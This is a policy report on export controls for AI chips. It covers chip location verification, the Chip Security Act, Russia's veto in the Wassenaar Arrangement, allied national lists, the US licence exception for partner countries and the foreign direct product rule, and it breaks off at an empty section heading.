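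### Chips that can prove where they are

Location verification would let BIS check where chips are without sending anyone. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found methods that measure delay the most promising. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to receive a reply signed with a secret key stored in the chip's hardware.

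No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, so it cannot be in China. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds.

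A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot remove delay to make it seem closer. IAPS therefore considers the method harder to fake than GPS, although it is much less precise. Its security depends on the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine in Singapore answer in the chip's place.

Early demonstrations can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but near a border it could raise false alarms or miss a chip that has crossed. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but in February 2026 it appeared to work only on the newer Blackwell generation, which would exclude the H200.

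The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. As introduced, it would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the legislative tracker Legis1.

The version of the bill that the committee passed in March 2026 could become law without requiring location verification for any chip. It requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose among these options and would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with the 180 days that Legis1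 gives.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out that audit visits need to be random or at very short notice, because a buyer that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips or move evidence before they arrive. The bill's word "periodic" does not guarantee that.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that governments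 could introduce in about a year, and Nvidia's own software makes it hard to accept that all such checks are infeasible.

The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report posted by Senator Banks's office, said senators would add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiations were continuing on 18 November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

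### What a chip's location leaves out

Even a perfect location check would not show BIS what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore. An American company might be using it to provide cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train models. The signal would be the same in both cases. A Chinese customer can also rent chips abroad without ever moving them.

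Supporters of location checks mostly accept this and defend a narrower use. Members of Tang and Tran's working group saw the signal as a way to decide which cases to investigate first. If a chip licensed for Malaysia stops responding or appears to be in another country, BIS has a reason to send someone. If the chip stays where it should be, BIS learns only that nobody has moved it. This answers the objection for smuggling but not for remote use.

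Some methods could reveal more about how chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to working. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Closer monitoring would also expose the activities of ordinary companies and researchers.

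A meter built into the chip could count the calculations it performs, which would help a government detect a very large training run. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and four more years before enough chips have them. Inspectors would still have to check the chips in person, but he argues that the meters need not be impossible to break as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspection can find, much as IAEA verification works.

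## How consensus failed after Russia's 2022 invasion

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both countries were members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Western governments soon restricted a broad range of exports to Russia. But they still had to meet Russian officials in the regimes, and they could not remove Russia or add an item to a control list without its consent.

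### A veto for every member and no way to expel one

All four regimes decide by consensus, so any government can veto list changes, new members and guidelines, and in some regimes also the public statement at the end of a meeting.

The consensus rule suits groups whose commitments are voluntary. A government is more likely to write a control list entry into its own law if it has agreed to the wording, and no majority can vote to restrict a smaller member's industry.

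But consensus also protects a member whose conduct the others find intolerable. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, according to CSIS's November 2024 commentary *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Expelling Russia would require the agreement of all 42 states, including Russia. The missile and nuclear regimes have the same problem.

Wassenaar's founding document requires applicants to produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation policies and maintain fully effective export controls. A state that stops meeting these conditions after it joins remains a member.

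The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement expected that some states would become dangerous. One of its stated purposes is to keep arms and sensitive dual-use items from military users in a state whose behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". But under the founding document, the arrangement will not be directed against any state, and members have to send notifications only about exports to non-members. These provisions work reasonably well when the dangerous state is outside the group, but in 2022 Russia was a member. The other members therefore had no duty to report exports they refused to Russia, while Russia continued to receive their reports about non-members.

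Members could fix this only by changing the rules, which also requires Russia's consent. The founders of a supplier group for AI chips would therefore be wise to agree on a suspension procedure at the start, before any of them knows who might face it.

Russia has good reasons to stay in Wassenaar. According to CSIS, it wants to preserve its international status, make sure that the regime does not turn against it, and veto proposals that could harm its economy or security.

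### The missile and nuclear regimes in 2022

The missile regime was in the most awkward position because Russia held its annually rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. According to Brockmann, most partners, including the heads of the regime's sub-groups, stopped working with the Russian chair on activities such as outreach.

As chair, Russia represented the regime to outsiders for about eight months while most of the other partners kept their distance. Russian officials made an outreach visit to Belarus, their ally, within a week of the invasion, and later went to the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan.

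All the partners still attended the October plenary in Montreux, where Switzerland took over the chair. Specialists held a joint session on the commercial space industry, whose rockets raise many of the same problems as missiles. The partners agreed on a few editorial changes and clarifications to the control list but could not agree on a public statement. Switzerland instead issued a short message for the regime's 35th anniversary and, in December, published its own report on the plenary.

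The Nuclear Suppliers Group had run into the same problem in Warsaw in June, when its members could not agree on a public account of their meeting. They did agree on two small technical changes to the dual-use list, which brought the entry on flow-forming machines into line with the group's limits on the dimensions of gas centrifuge rotors. They also finished a scheduled review of the document that explains the group's history and role.

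A missing statement does little direct harm to export controls, since licensing officers work from the lists, but it shows how little the members could agree to say about a war between two of them.

### What Russia blocked at Wassenaar

Wassenaar avoided this embarrassment because its regular plenary ends with a statement from the chair, which does not need consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the December 2022 meeting as the first plenary since 2019 and attributes the gap to the pandemic.

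Members had submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 list review. In 2014, Evans had put the average at about 60 a year. Members agreed to add certain electric motors that drive submarines and supersonic flight technology to the list, and they updated the controls on high-performance computers and some lasers. They also removed the expiry notes from earlier entries on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools, so those controls no longer lapse automatically.

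Since 2022, Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals, according to SIPRI. The main failures concerned technologies that many governments were eager to control. Members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and controls on all three later appeared in national and EU law. The SIPRI yearbook's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure to agree on several additions in 2025 to a Russian veto.

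The dispute also affected AI hardware. In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU list to include technologies that Russia had blocked, according to a European Parliament research briefing described in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The new categories included chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits.

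Russia still allowed some changes to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reports another round of list updates under India's chairmanship. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports that in December 2024 members adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance additive manufacturing, so some proposals passed even within one contested field.

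The Wassenaar Arrangement's results in December 2025 look more limited than the previous year's. The chair's summary included no new controls, unlike the previous year's statement. Members updated entries including those on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, and removed a few outdated ones. They also revised their compliance advice for companies, briefed non-members on list changes and stayed in contact with specialists in the missile and nuclear regimes. The next plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due in Vienna in December 2026.

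It is hard to know how much of the delay Russia caused, because Wassenaar keeps its deliberations confidential and outsiders rarely learn who objected to a proposal or why. In his review of 2022, Brockmann expected the proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing to need more time regardless of the geopolitical situation. CSIS estimates that a new technology can take up to three years to reach the control list.

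### The Australia Group without Russia

The Australia Group offers a natural comparison, because it works in much the same way and Russia has never been a member.

| Regime | Russia a member? | Public statement after the 2022 plenary | List changes in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | No | Agreed, with strong condemnation of Russia | Marine toxins added, cholera toxin removed, some pathogen entries adjusted |
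| Missile Technology Control Regime | Yes | No agreed statement; chair's report two months later | A few editorial changes and clarifications |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | No agreed statement | Two small technical changes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | Chair's statement, as usual | New entries on submarine motors and supersonic flight, plus updates |

In July 2022 the Australia Group's members strongly condemned Russia's actions, and they have continued to criticise Russia by name. At the June 2026 plenary, they expressed concern about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of the opposition figure Alexei Navalny and discussed chemical and biological proliferation by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

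The group could also respond to the war in its own field. Members deplored the confirmed use of riot control agents on the battlefield against Ukraine. They also renewed a call for all countries to strictly control exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent that has civilian uses. Russian forces have allegedly used it in Ukraine. Russia would probably have blocked a similar statement in Vienna.

The comparison is less useful for judging how well the regimes update their lists. The Australia Group already had the easier task before the war, and its members have less money at stake in a marine toxin than chipmaking countries have in semiconductors. Wassenaar still created new entries in 2022, even with Russia participating. The table therefore cannot show that Wassenaar would have agreed on quantum computers quickly if Russia had been absent.

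A growing number of Wassenaar members adopted controls at home on items they had proposed and discussed there, so by then they had technical definitions they were willing to enforce. That makes it harder to blame the continuing failure to agree at Wassenaar mainly on the difficulty of writing the entries. It doesn't prove that all the other members agreed, because some may have been glad to let Russia take the blame for blocking a control they also disliked.

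### Less American involvement and more bargaining

Russia is only part of the problem. The United States helped found all four regimes and, until recently, led them. Under President Biden, it often imposed controls on China that went beyond the shared lists, but it still actively supported the regimes' work. In March 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI.

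The United States and Russia had usually sent two of the largest delegations to Wassenaar's Experts Group. Russia was now vetoing major additions to the control lists, and the United States was limiting its officials' travel. SIPRI identifies no proposal that failed because American officials were absent, so the damage from their absence is harder to trace than the damage from a veto. But their absence could matter a great deal for entries on advanced chips, because American officials have spent years writing controls on them.

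The United States has also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. This undermines the regimes because a shared control list depends on members believing that the listed items are dangerous. If one government offers to lift a control in return for a trade concession, the others may reasonably doubt that the control had much to do with security.

China has done much the same. Since 2023 it has extended its export controls to critical minerals and the technology for processing them, and has used the controls to respond to American technology restrictions and tariffs. It also targeted Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. In July 2026 China placed 14 European entities on an export control list in retaliation for EU penalties on 14 Chinese enterprises (ABC News, *China slaps export controls on 14 EU entities for Russia-related sanctions*,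 2026). Because the numbers match, the listing looks more like a tit-for-tat response than the result of 14 separate risk assessments.

China describes its controls as a way to protect national security and meet its non-proliferation obligations. In a white paper published at the end of 2025, it stressed its active role in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But SIPRI points out that the controls extend far beyond the regimes' lists, and that China has introduced some suddenly and then quickly withdrawn them, without a clear technical justification. Each new round of controls also adds work for licensing offices that were already stretched.

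Cooperation outside the regimes has also weakened. According to SIPRI, Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated during 2025 because American policy changed. A smaller group of allies would remove the Russian veto, but it would still need the United States to take part.

### Whether the regimes are obsolete

Critics, particularly in the United States, argue that the regimes are outdated and cannot keep up with new technology. They point to how quickly Western states agreed on trade restrictions against Russia in 2022 as evidence that a different arrangement would work better.

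China's progress adds to their case, because it weakens the reason for listing an item. The South China Morning Post reported in February 2026 that China had become a key producer of semiconductors and quantum computing components with potential military uses.

Writing for SIPRI in June 2026, Bromley and Maletta made the opposite case. They argued that the regimes' lists are still the main reference for members and many other countries, and that proposals for a replacement have gained little support. They also credited Wassenaar with providing the forum where governments discussed the controls they later adopted separately.

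The regimes' survival is fairly weak evidence that they work, since an institution can last for years just because nobody wants the trouble of replacing it. SIPRI found no significant efforts to dismantle the existing instruments in 2025, and its previous year's edition reported the same. SIPRI took this as a sign that many states still value the instruments, but it could also mean that those states had more urgent priorities.

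Governments' use of the lists is stronger evidence. Brockmann notes that even the restrictions critics hold up as an alternative relied partly on the regimes' lists to define which dual-use goods Russia could no longer buy. A coalition can act quickly when it can use technical definitions that others have spent decades writing. CSIS, which is more critical of Wassenaar, also acknowledges that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members.

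Brockmann adds that many critics confuse two aims. The regimes exist to stop weapons from spreading and to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, but much of the criticism concerns how well they help one power compete with another. For AI, the regimes' approach is much better suited to keeping a dangerous capability away from every buyer who might misuse it than to keeping the United States ahead of China, which was always a poor fit for a group that promises not to target any state.

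SIPRI has the better argument about the existing lists, which governments still use and would struggle to replace, but the critics are right about new controls on contested technologies. A government that wants shared limits on a new kind of AI chip within a year cannot count on Wassenaar for them, and couldn't have before 2022 either, because the process is slow.

SIPRI suggests that members could try to draw China in, for example by reviewing its pending applications to the Australia Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar. It is unclear whether the Wassenaar application exists. A diplomatic source in Vienna told The South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied", although the two sides held five rounds of talks that ended in 2008.

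Admitting China would bring a major supplier under the shared rules, but it would need the consent of the United States and Japan, which might see it as a political victory for Beijing. It would also give a veto to the country that many recent chip controls are meant to restrict. The lists might therefore become more relevant but even harder to update.

### Expelling Russia, leaving or working around it

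American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The phrase referred both to excluding Russia and to continuing without its involvement. According to CSIS, the officials had reached no conclusion by November 2024.

Expelling Russia would be the simplest solution, but Wassenaar's rules do not allow it. Even if the other 41 members found a way around the rules, some might object to the precedent and leave too, an outcome CSIS calls "minus several". Their departure would weaken Wassenaar, since its broad membership, which includes India and Turkey, is one of its strengths. CSIS cites few precedents from other organizations. In one, the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

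The members who want to move ahead could instead leave and form a new regime. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, after CoCom closed, its members kept using its lists as a basis for national controls until a successor was ready. Today's members could do the same with Wassenaar's lists, which are public.

CoCom's members were allies who all agreed to end it, whereas closing Wassenaar would require Russia's consent. The other members would therefore have to leave and persuade enough countries to join them. Many countries have built their own export control laws around Wassenaar's lists, and CSIS warns that dissolving it could undermine those laws. European governments also worry that a new group would openly target China and damage their trade with it.

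A smaller Western group would probably face more opposition from poorer countries too, because a group made up only of American allies would find it even harder to answer the charge that it is a cartel. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a third resolution similar to the one from 2022. SIPRI reports that many states view these resolutions as a criticism of the regimes and a threat to their long-term viability.

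The remaining option is to work around Russia, and most of the interested governments have done so. They stay in Wassenaar, discuss proposals there and adopt blocked controls under their own laws. In September 2024 the United States also began waiving individual licences for certain exports to countries with equivalent controls.

In Europe, the main obstacle has been legal. The Commission says the EU generally cannot adopt common controls independently of the regimes, because the member states, not the Commission, belong to groups such as Wassenaar. Surveillance technology is an exception. In May 2024, EU ministers reviewed a Commission proposal for a new legal framework that would let member states adopt controls discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia had vetoed them.

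European industry groups disagreed about how to respond. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to implement the proposals under discussion even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish technology and defence associations called for a separate EU regime. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the deadlock was leading governments to make uncoordinated decisions.

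The Commission has since added some of the blocked items to the common EU list. The Brussels Times reported that the September 2026 update included "additional commitments accepted by EU Member States within the Wassenaar Arrangement", as well as decisions that all Wassenaar members had taken. The Commission seems to treat commitments that EU governments made at Wassenaar as a sufficient basis for EU law even where Russia prevented a formal decision, so Wassenaar remains useful to the EU without consensus.

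More than half of EU countries have their own controls in addition to the common list, according to WorldECR. Goods move freely within the EU, so an item that needs an export licence in one country can go to another that does not control it and leave the EU from there. The Commission has warned of an "incoherent patchwork".

Working around Russia also depends on governments choosing to match each other's controls, because no Wassenaar decision commits them to do so. If enough decline, CSIS expects that the United States may go back to applying its own rules to companies in other countries.

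## National lists and licence exceptions agreed outside Wassenaar

The national controls that governments have adopted since 2024 to get round Russia's veto use similar technical wording. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), reporting an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes the quantum technology controls as largely harmonised but legally separate. The United States encourages this harmonisation by waiving individual licences for exports to countries whose controls match its own.

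### Parallel lists in 2024

France introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors on 2 February 2024. According to CSIS's timeline, Britain followed in March, Canada in June, Italy in July, and Spain and Australia in August. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Finland acted between 6 and 15 September, and Norway in October. Switzerland joined them the following year, according to The Quantum Insider's *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies* (2025).

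Japan said it wanted to supplement Wassenaar, and Britain cited weaknesses in the multilateral system. Norway said buyers can get round a control unless as many countries as possible adopt it.

The entries on gate-all-around transistors show how closely the lists match. The most advanced chips use these transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, reducing leakage at very small sizes. The American entry, 3E905, covers technology for developing or producing integrated circuits with this structure. The EU entry, 3E505, is almost identical, judging by the wording that AFM, a Spanish machine-tool association, quotes. In the American government's judgement, Britain had an equivalent control by September 2024. British regulations in December 2025 broadly aligned Britain's list with the EU's, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*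 (2025).

Controls with the same wording can still apply to different situations. American law also covers deemed exports, so a chip laboratory in Texas needs a licence before it shares this technology with a newly hired Chinese engineer. Engineers already employed there on 6 September 2024 can keep their access under a general licence, which requires annual reports. EU controls centre on items that leave EU territory, so a company in Eindhoven could generally share the technology with the same engineer without an export licence.

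Exporters can misread a control code because it may cover different items on different national lists. The American entry 3A901 covers components for quantum computers. In the unofficial English text of the *National Control List* (2024) from Aalto University in Finland, part of entry 3A901 covers powerful processors, including the graphics chips used for AI.

### The American licence exception of September 2024

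The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) created the licence exception in the same rule that introduced the American controls, which took effect on 6 September. The law firm Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) calls the framework plurilateral, meaning based on agreement among a limited group of countries.

The rule first requires a licence to export the new items to any country. By default, BIS approves applications for most Wassenaar members and refuses those for China, Russia and countries under a US arms embargo. For other destinations, it considers case by case whether the export could add to the military strength of a country of concern or destabilise a region.

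The exception, called Implemented Export Controls, lets American companies ship the items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls, and lets buyers pass them on within that group. To qualify, a country's list must cover the item with technical thresholds and definitions that substantially align with the American ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security assesses countries separately for each item, so a country can qualify for one and not another. Its *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, dated 2 December 2024, names 14 partner countries, of which only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for every item.

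| Item and US code | Partners that qualified by 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers (4A906) | All 14: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, Spain |
| Gate-all-around transistor technology (3E905) | 13: all except New Zealand |
| Cryogenic cooling systems (3A904) | 6: Britain, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway |
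| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography (3B001.q) | 5: Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Metal 3D printers (2B910) | 5: Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway |

Under this table, an American company that makes refrigerators for cooling quantum processors to near absolute zero could ship one to Germany without a licence but had to apply for a licence to ship the same machine to France. BIS would probably have approved the French application, so the exception mainly saves time and paperwork. Those savings still matter to companies that ship parts back and forth, particularly because the rule bars most other licence exceptions for these items.

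A state that lists an item before its competitors do normally burdens its own exporters and gets nothing in return. Under this arrangement, it gets easier access to American products, even if no other country follows. It doesn't need to sign a treaty or persuade Russia, and BIS can recognise its controls within days. On 17 September 2024, 11 days after the rule took effect, BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan by posting a new table on its website. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) updated the table's date in the regulations.

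Experts cited by CSIS expected this kind of licensing to be the future of export controls and thought it already worked like a multilateral regime. Formally, it is a stopgap, because American law requires the government to keep trying to get these technologies added to the relevant regime's list.

The exception leaves a large gap for AI because it covers some of the equipment and know-how for making advanced chips but not finished AI chips. The United States controls those chips under separate entries, so an ally does not get easier access to Nvidia's best processors by copying the quantum entries.

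### From national lists to a common EU list

EU countries moved more slowly because they share a common control list but issue licences nationally. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission, which publishes a compilation of the national lists. The first appeared on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023).

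Publication matters because Article 10 lets member states require a licence for an item on another member state's national list. If the Netherlands lists a machine, for example, Finland can require a licence to export it from Finland without adding it to Finnish law. But the Finnish authorities have to decide to do so and tell the exporter, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*. Differences between national lists therefore remained a loophole wherever governments did not use this power.

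National lists multiplied quickly and could differ in language, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* describe a procedure for coordinating new lists that the Commission recommended in April 2025.

Five months later, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) moved many of the blocked items onto the EU's common list. The Commission adopted it on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November. It added chipmaking equipment, advanced computing circuits, quantum computers and their cooling systems, and metal 3D printers, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. All 27 member states, including those that had never written a national list, now had to control these items.

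National lists shrank but did not disappear. Denmark withdrew its list in March 2026 (Lester, 2026, *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list*). In July the Commission published another compilation of these lists, with entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. According to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026), Finland's entries covered high-performance chips such as graphics processors, along with related computers and technology.

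Finland may have kept these entries because the common list does not cover every chip it wants to control. Some may also be left over from earlier controls. On 5 November 2026, the Finnish government proposed changes to remove overlaps with EU law, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Export Control News* (2026). The September 2026 update to the common list took effect on 20 November.

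### Whether the Commission had the power

The 2025 update raised the question of whether the Commission could list items Wassenaar had never adopted. Article 17 of the dual-use regulation allows the Commission to amend the common list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the export control regimes or have accepted by ratifying treaties.

The European Commission argued that governments can accept a commitment before the regime adopts it. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". In the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the Commission argued that Article 17 covers such commitments even if they are not yet on Wassenaar's list.

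This reading goes further than the text supports. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so it is hard to see how a proposal that failed there could commit anyone. Arguably, the 27 governments made a promise to each other and called it a Wassenaar commitment. Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, so it could not have accepted anything as a member.

The Commission's earlier position also counts against it. *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) reports that EU ministers discussed a new law for this purpose in May 2024, and that the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed their commitment to keep working on it. The Commission would have had little need for new legislation if Article 17 already gave it this power.

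In the Commission's favour, Article 17 refers to what members have accepted and does not explicitly require the regime to have adopted it. The governments whose powers were at stake had all agreed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents those governments, had two months to object, and the regulation then took effect. The update looks politically secure, though a company refused a licence could still challenge the listing in court.

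The Commission based its power on all the member states having accepted the commitments, so a single EU government could probably block a future addition by declining to accept it, as any Wassenaar member can. The EU is a much smaller group than Wassenaar's 42 members and does not include Russia, but its members still have different commercial interests.

### What allied law allows

Allies that list the same items as the United States still cannot do everything it does with its controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compared American powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

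All these governments control the items on the regimes' lists, and most can add others. The Netherlands used Article 9 for its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, and Japan used a 1949 trade law for its own. The study therefore concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why allies have not matched American controls on AI chips and equipment. Political will and the capacity to enforce the rules also matter.

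Allies have fewer ways than the United States to block a particular customer. The US Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence to receive American goods, often including goods not on the control list. The EU has no equivalent in its export controls and has to use sanctions against named companies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named buyers, but Japan's list covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. CSIS found no ally that had publicly placed such controls on Chinese AI or semiconductor companies.

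Controls on uses and services have a similar gap. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to supply unlisted items for advanced chip production in China, and for American citizens to help with it. It justified the controls on citizens by arguing that such production could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The allies in the study do not accept that reasoning, so their controls on services do not cover chipmaking. Some restrict such help by other means. South Korea, for instance, has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China.

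No ally has a meaningful equivalent to the American rules that reach products made abroad. The study illustrates the problem with a dispute between two American allies. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal and defeated much of the control's purpose.

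China has gone further than the allies. It has passed at least five laws on economic security since 2020, and its rules now allow an entity list, controls on particular countries and controls that apply abroad. An ally that adopted American-style powers would therefore be doing what China has already done, though it might make its trading partners nervous.

### Weak points of the arrangement

Two governments can control the same item and still make different licensing decisions. The American test for equivalence compares technical parameters, so a country could list quantum computers, approve every sale to China and still appear to meet it. In practice, most applications to sell controlled American chips to China faced a presumption of denial when CSIS wrote its study, while Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption under its new equipment controls.

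The partners also have no common system for reporting refused licences, although sharing that information was supposed to make their matching lists work. Wassenaar's denial notices cover only items on its own list, which doesn't include the blocked technologies. If Britain refuses to license the sale of a quantum computer to a suspicious buyer, no Wassenaar rule requires it to warn Japan. EU members consult each other about refusals under EU law, and allied officials can share information informally, but Canada or Australia may never hear about a case.

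This matters less for American products than for European or Japanese products with no significant American content. Re-exporting an American product from a partner country to China still requires American permission, but a buyer of the other products can try one supplier after another.

The arrangement also depends on BIS, which alone decides whether a partner's controls are equivalent. Only eight of the EU's 27 members appeared in the December 2024 table. Since November 2025, all 27 have had the same entries for quantum computers, cooling systems and metal 3D printers, so BIS would struggle to give a technical reason for treating them differently. But an excluded country has no procedure for demanding recognition or appealing against a refusal.

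Following American controls has drawbacks even for a country that qualifies for every licence exception. RUSI, a British defence think tank, considers coordination among the partners crucial to making the controls effective and limiting the damage to their own industries. But it adds that tracking American rules closely leaves Britain less freedom to set its own. The same seems to be true of EU member states. Their quantum controls largely mirror American policy, according to research by Peter Davis, Timo Minssen and Mateo Aboy summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*.

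Washington can also reward countries for reasons other than adopting matching controls. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into the country group with the most favourable access to licence exceptions, according to the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). The change carried conditions and treated advanced computing separately. A country that can get favourable treatment through a bilateral deal has less reason to spend years building an equivalent control system.

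South Korea, a major producer of memory chips and chipmaking equipment, was not in the table of 2 December 2024. That day, the United States extended its controls to some of the equipment and advanced memory that South Korean companies sell from South Korea. CSIS noted that the country might get an exemption later if it adopted equivalent controls.

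## The foreign direct product rule as a substitute for allied agreement

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) let the United States extend its controls to equipment sold from South Korea. Under this rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over goods that companies make abroad with certain American technology, software or machines, even if the goods never enter the United States. BIS doesn't need an ally's consent to do this, but it exempts some countries that adopt similar controls, so the rule also pressures allies to write their own.

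### How the rule works

BIS's *Part 734* sets out the FDPR, which is a family of rules with the same structure. To apply one, a company has to establish what the product is, which American technology went into making it, and where it is going or who will use it.

The rule can cover goods whose maker used American technology directly, such as chip design software. It can also cover goods made with a factory machine, if the machine is a product of specified US technology and is essential to production. Essential equipment includes testing equipment.

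A product that meets all the conditions is "subject to" the US export regulations, but its seller does not always need a licence. The seller must check the product, destination and user against the licensing rules, much as a US exporter would. BIS can also notify a single company that its foreign-made product is covered.

The de minimis rule concerns what a product contains, whereas the FDPR concerns how it was made. Under the de minimis rule, US jurisdiction generally applies when controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of a foreign product's value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. A $10 million German machine bound for China would fall under US jurisdiction on this ground if it contained $3 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $2 million. For some sensitive items, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

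### A Chinese chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a Chinese company designs a phone processor and orders 100,000 units from a factory in Taiwan. The chips contain no American parts, so the de minimis rule does not apply.

The factory almost certainly uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, the large American toolmakers. These machines are products of US technology, and the factory cannot make the chips without them, so the order meets the technology condition. This is true even if the toolmaker built the machines in Malaysia rather than the United States, or if the chips leave Taiwan as unfinished wafers.

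The result then depends on the customer. If the customer is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, the chips are subject to US rules and the factory needs a licence, because a footnote beside Huawei's name on the Entity List triggers this version of the FDPR. The rule also applies if Huawei is only a middleman, or if the factory knows that another company will put the chips into equipment Huawei has ordered. If the customer is an unlisted maker of cheap phones, the footnote does not apply, and the factory can probably ship an ordinary processor without asking BIS. A powerful AI chip would fall under a separate version based on performance.

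Taiwan's government has no say in this. The factory complies because it needs American machines, parts and software. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States could in theory punish a company that breaks the rule by cutting off its access to American technology, fining it and even seizing its assets. The FDPR therefore works only while competitive factories depend on American suppliers.

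### From Huawei in 2020 to chipmaking equipment in 2024

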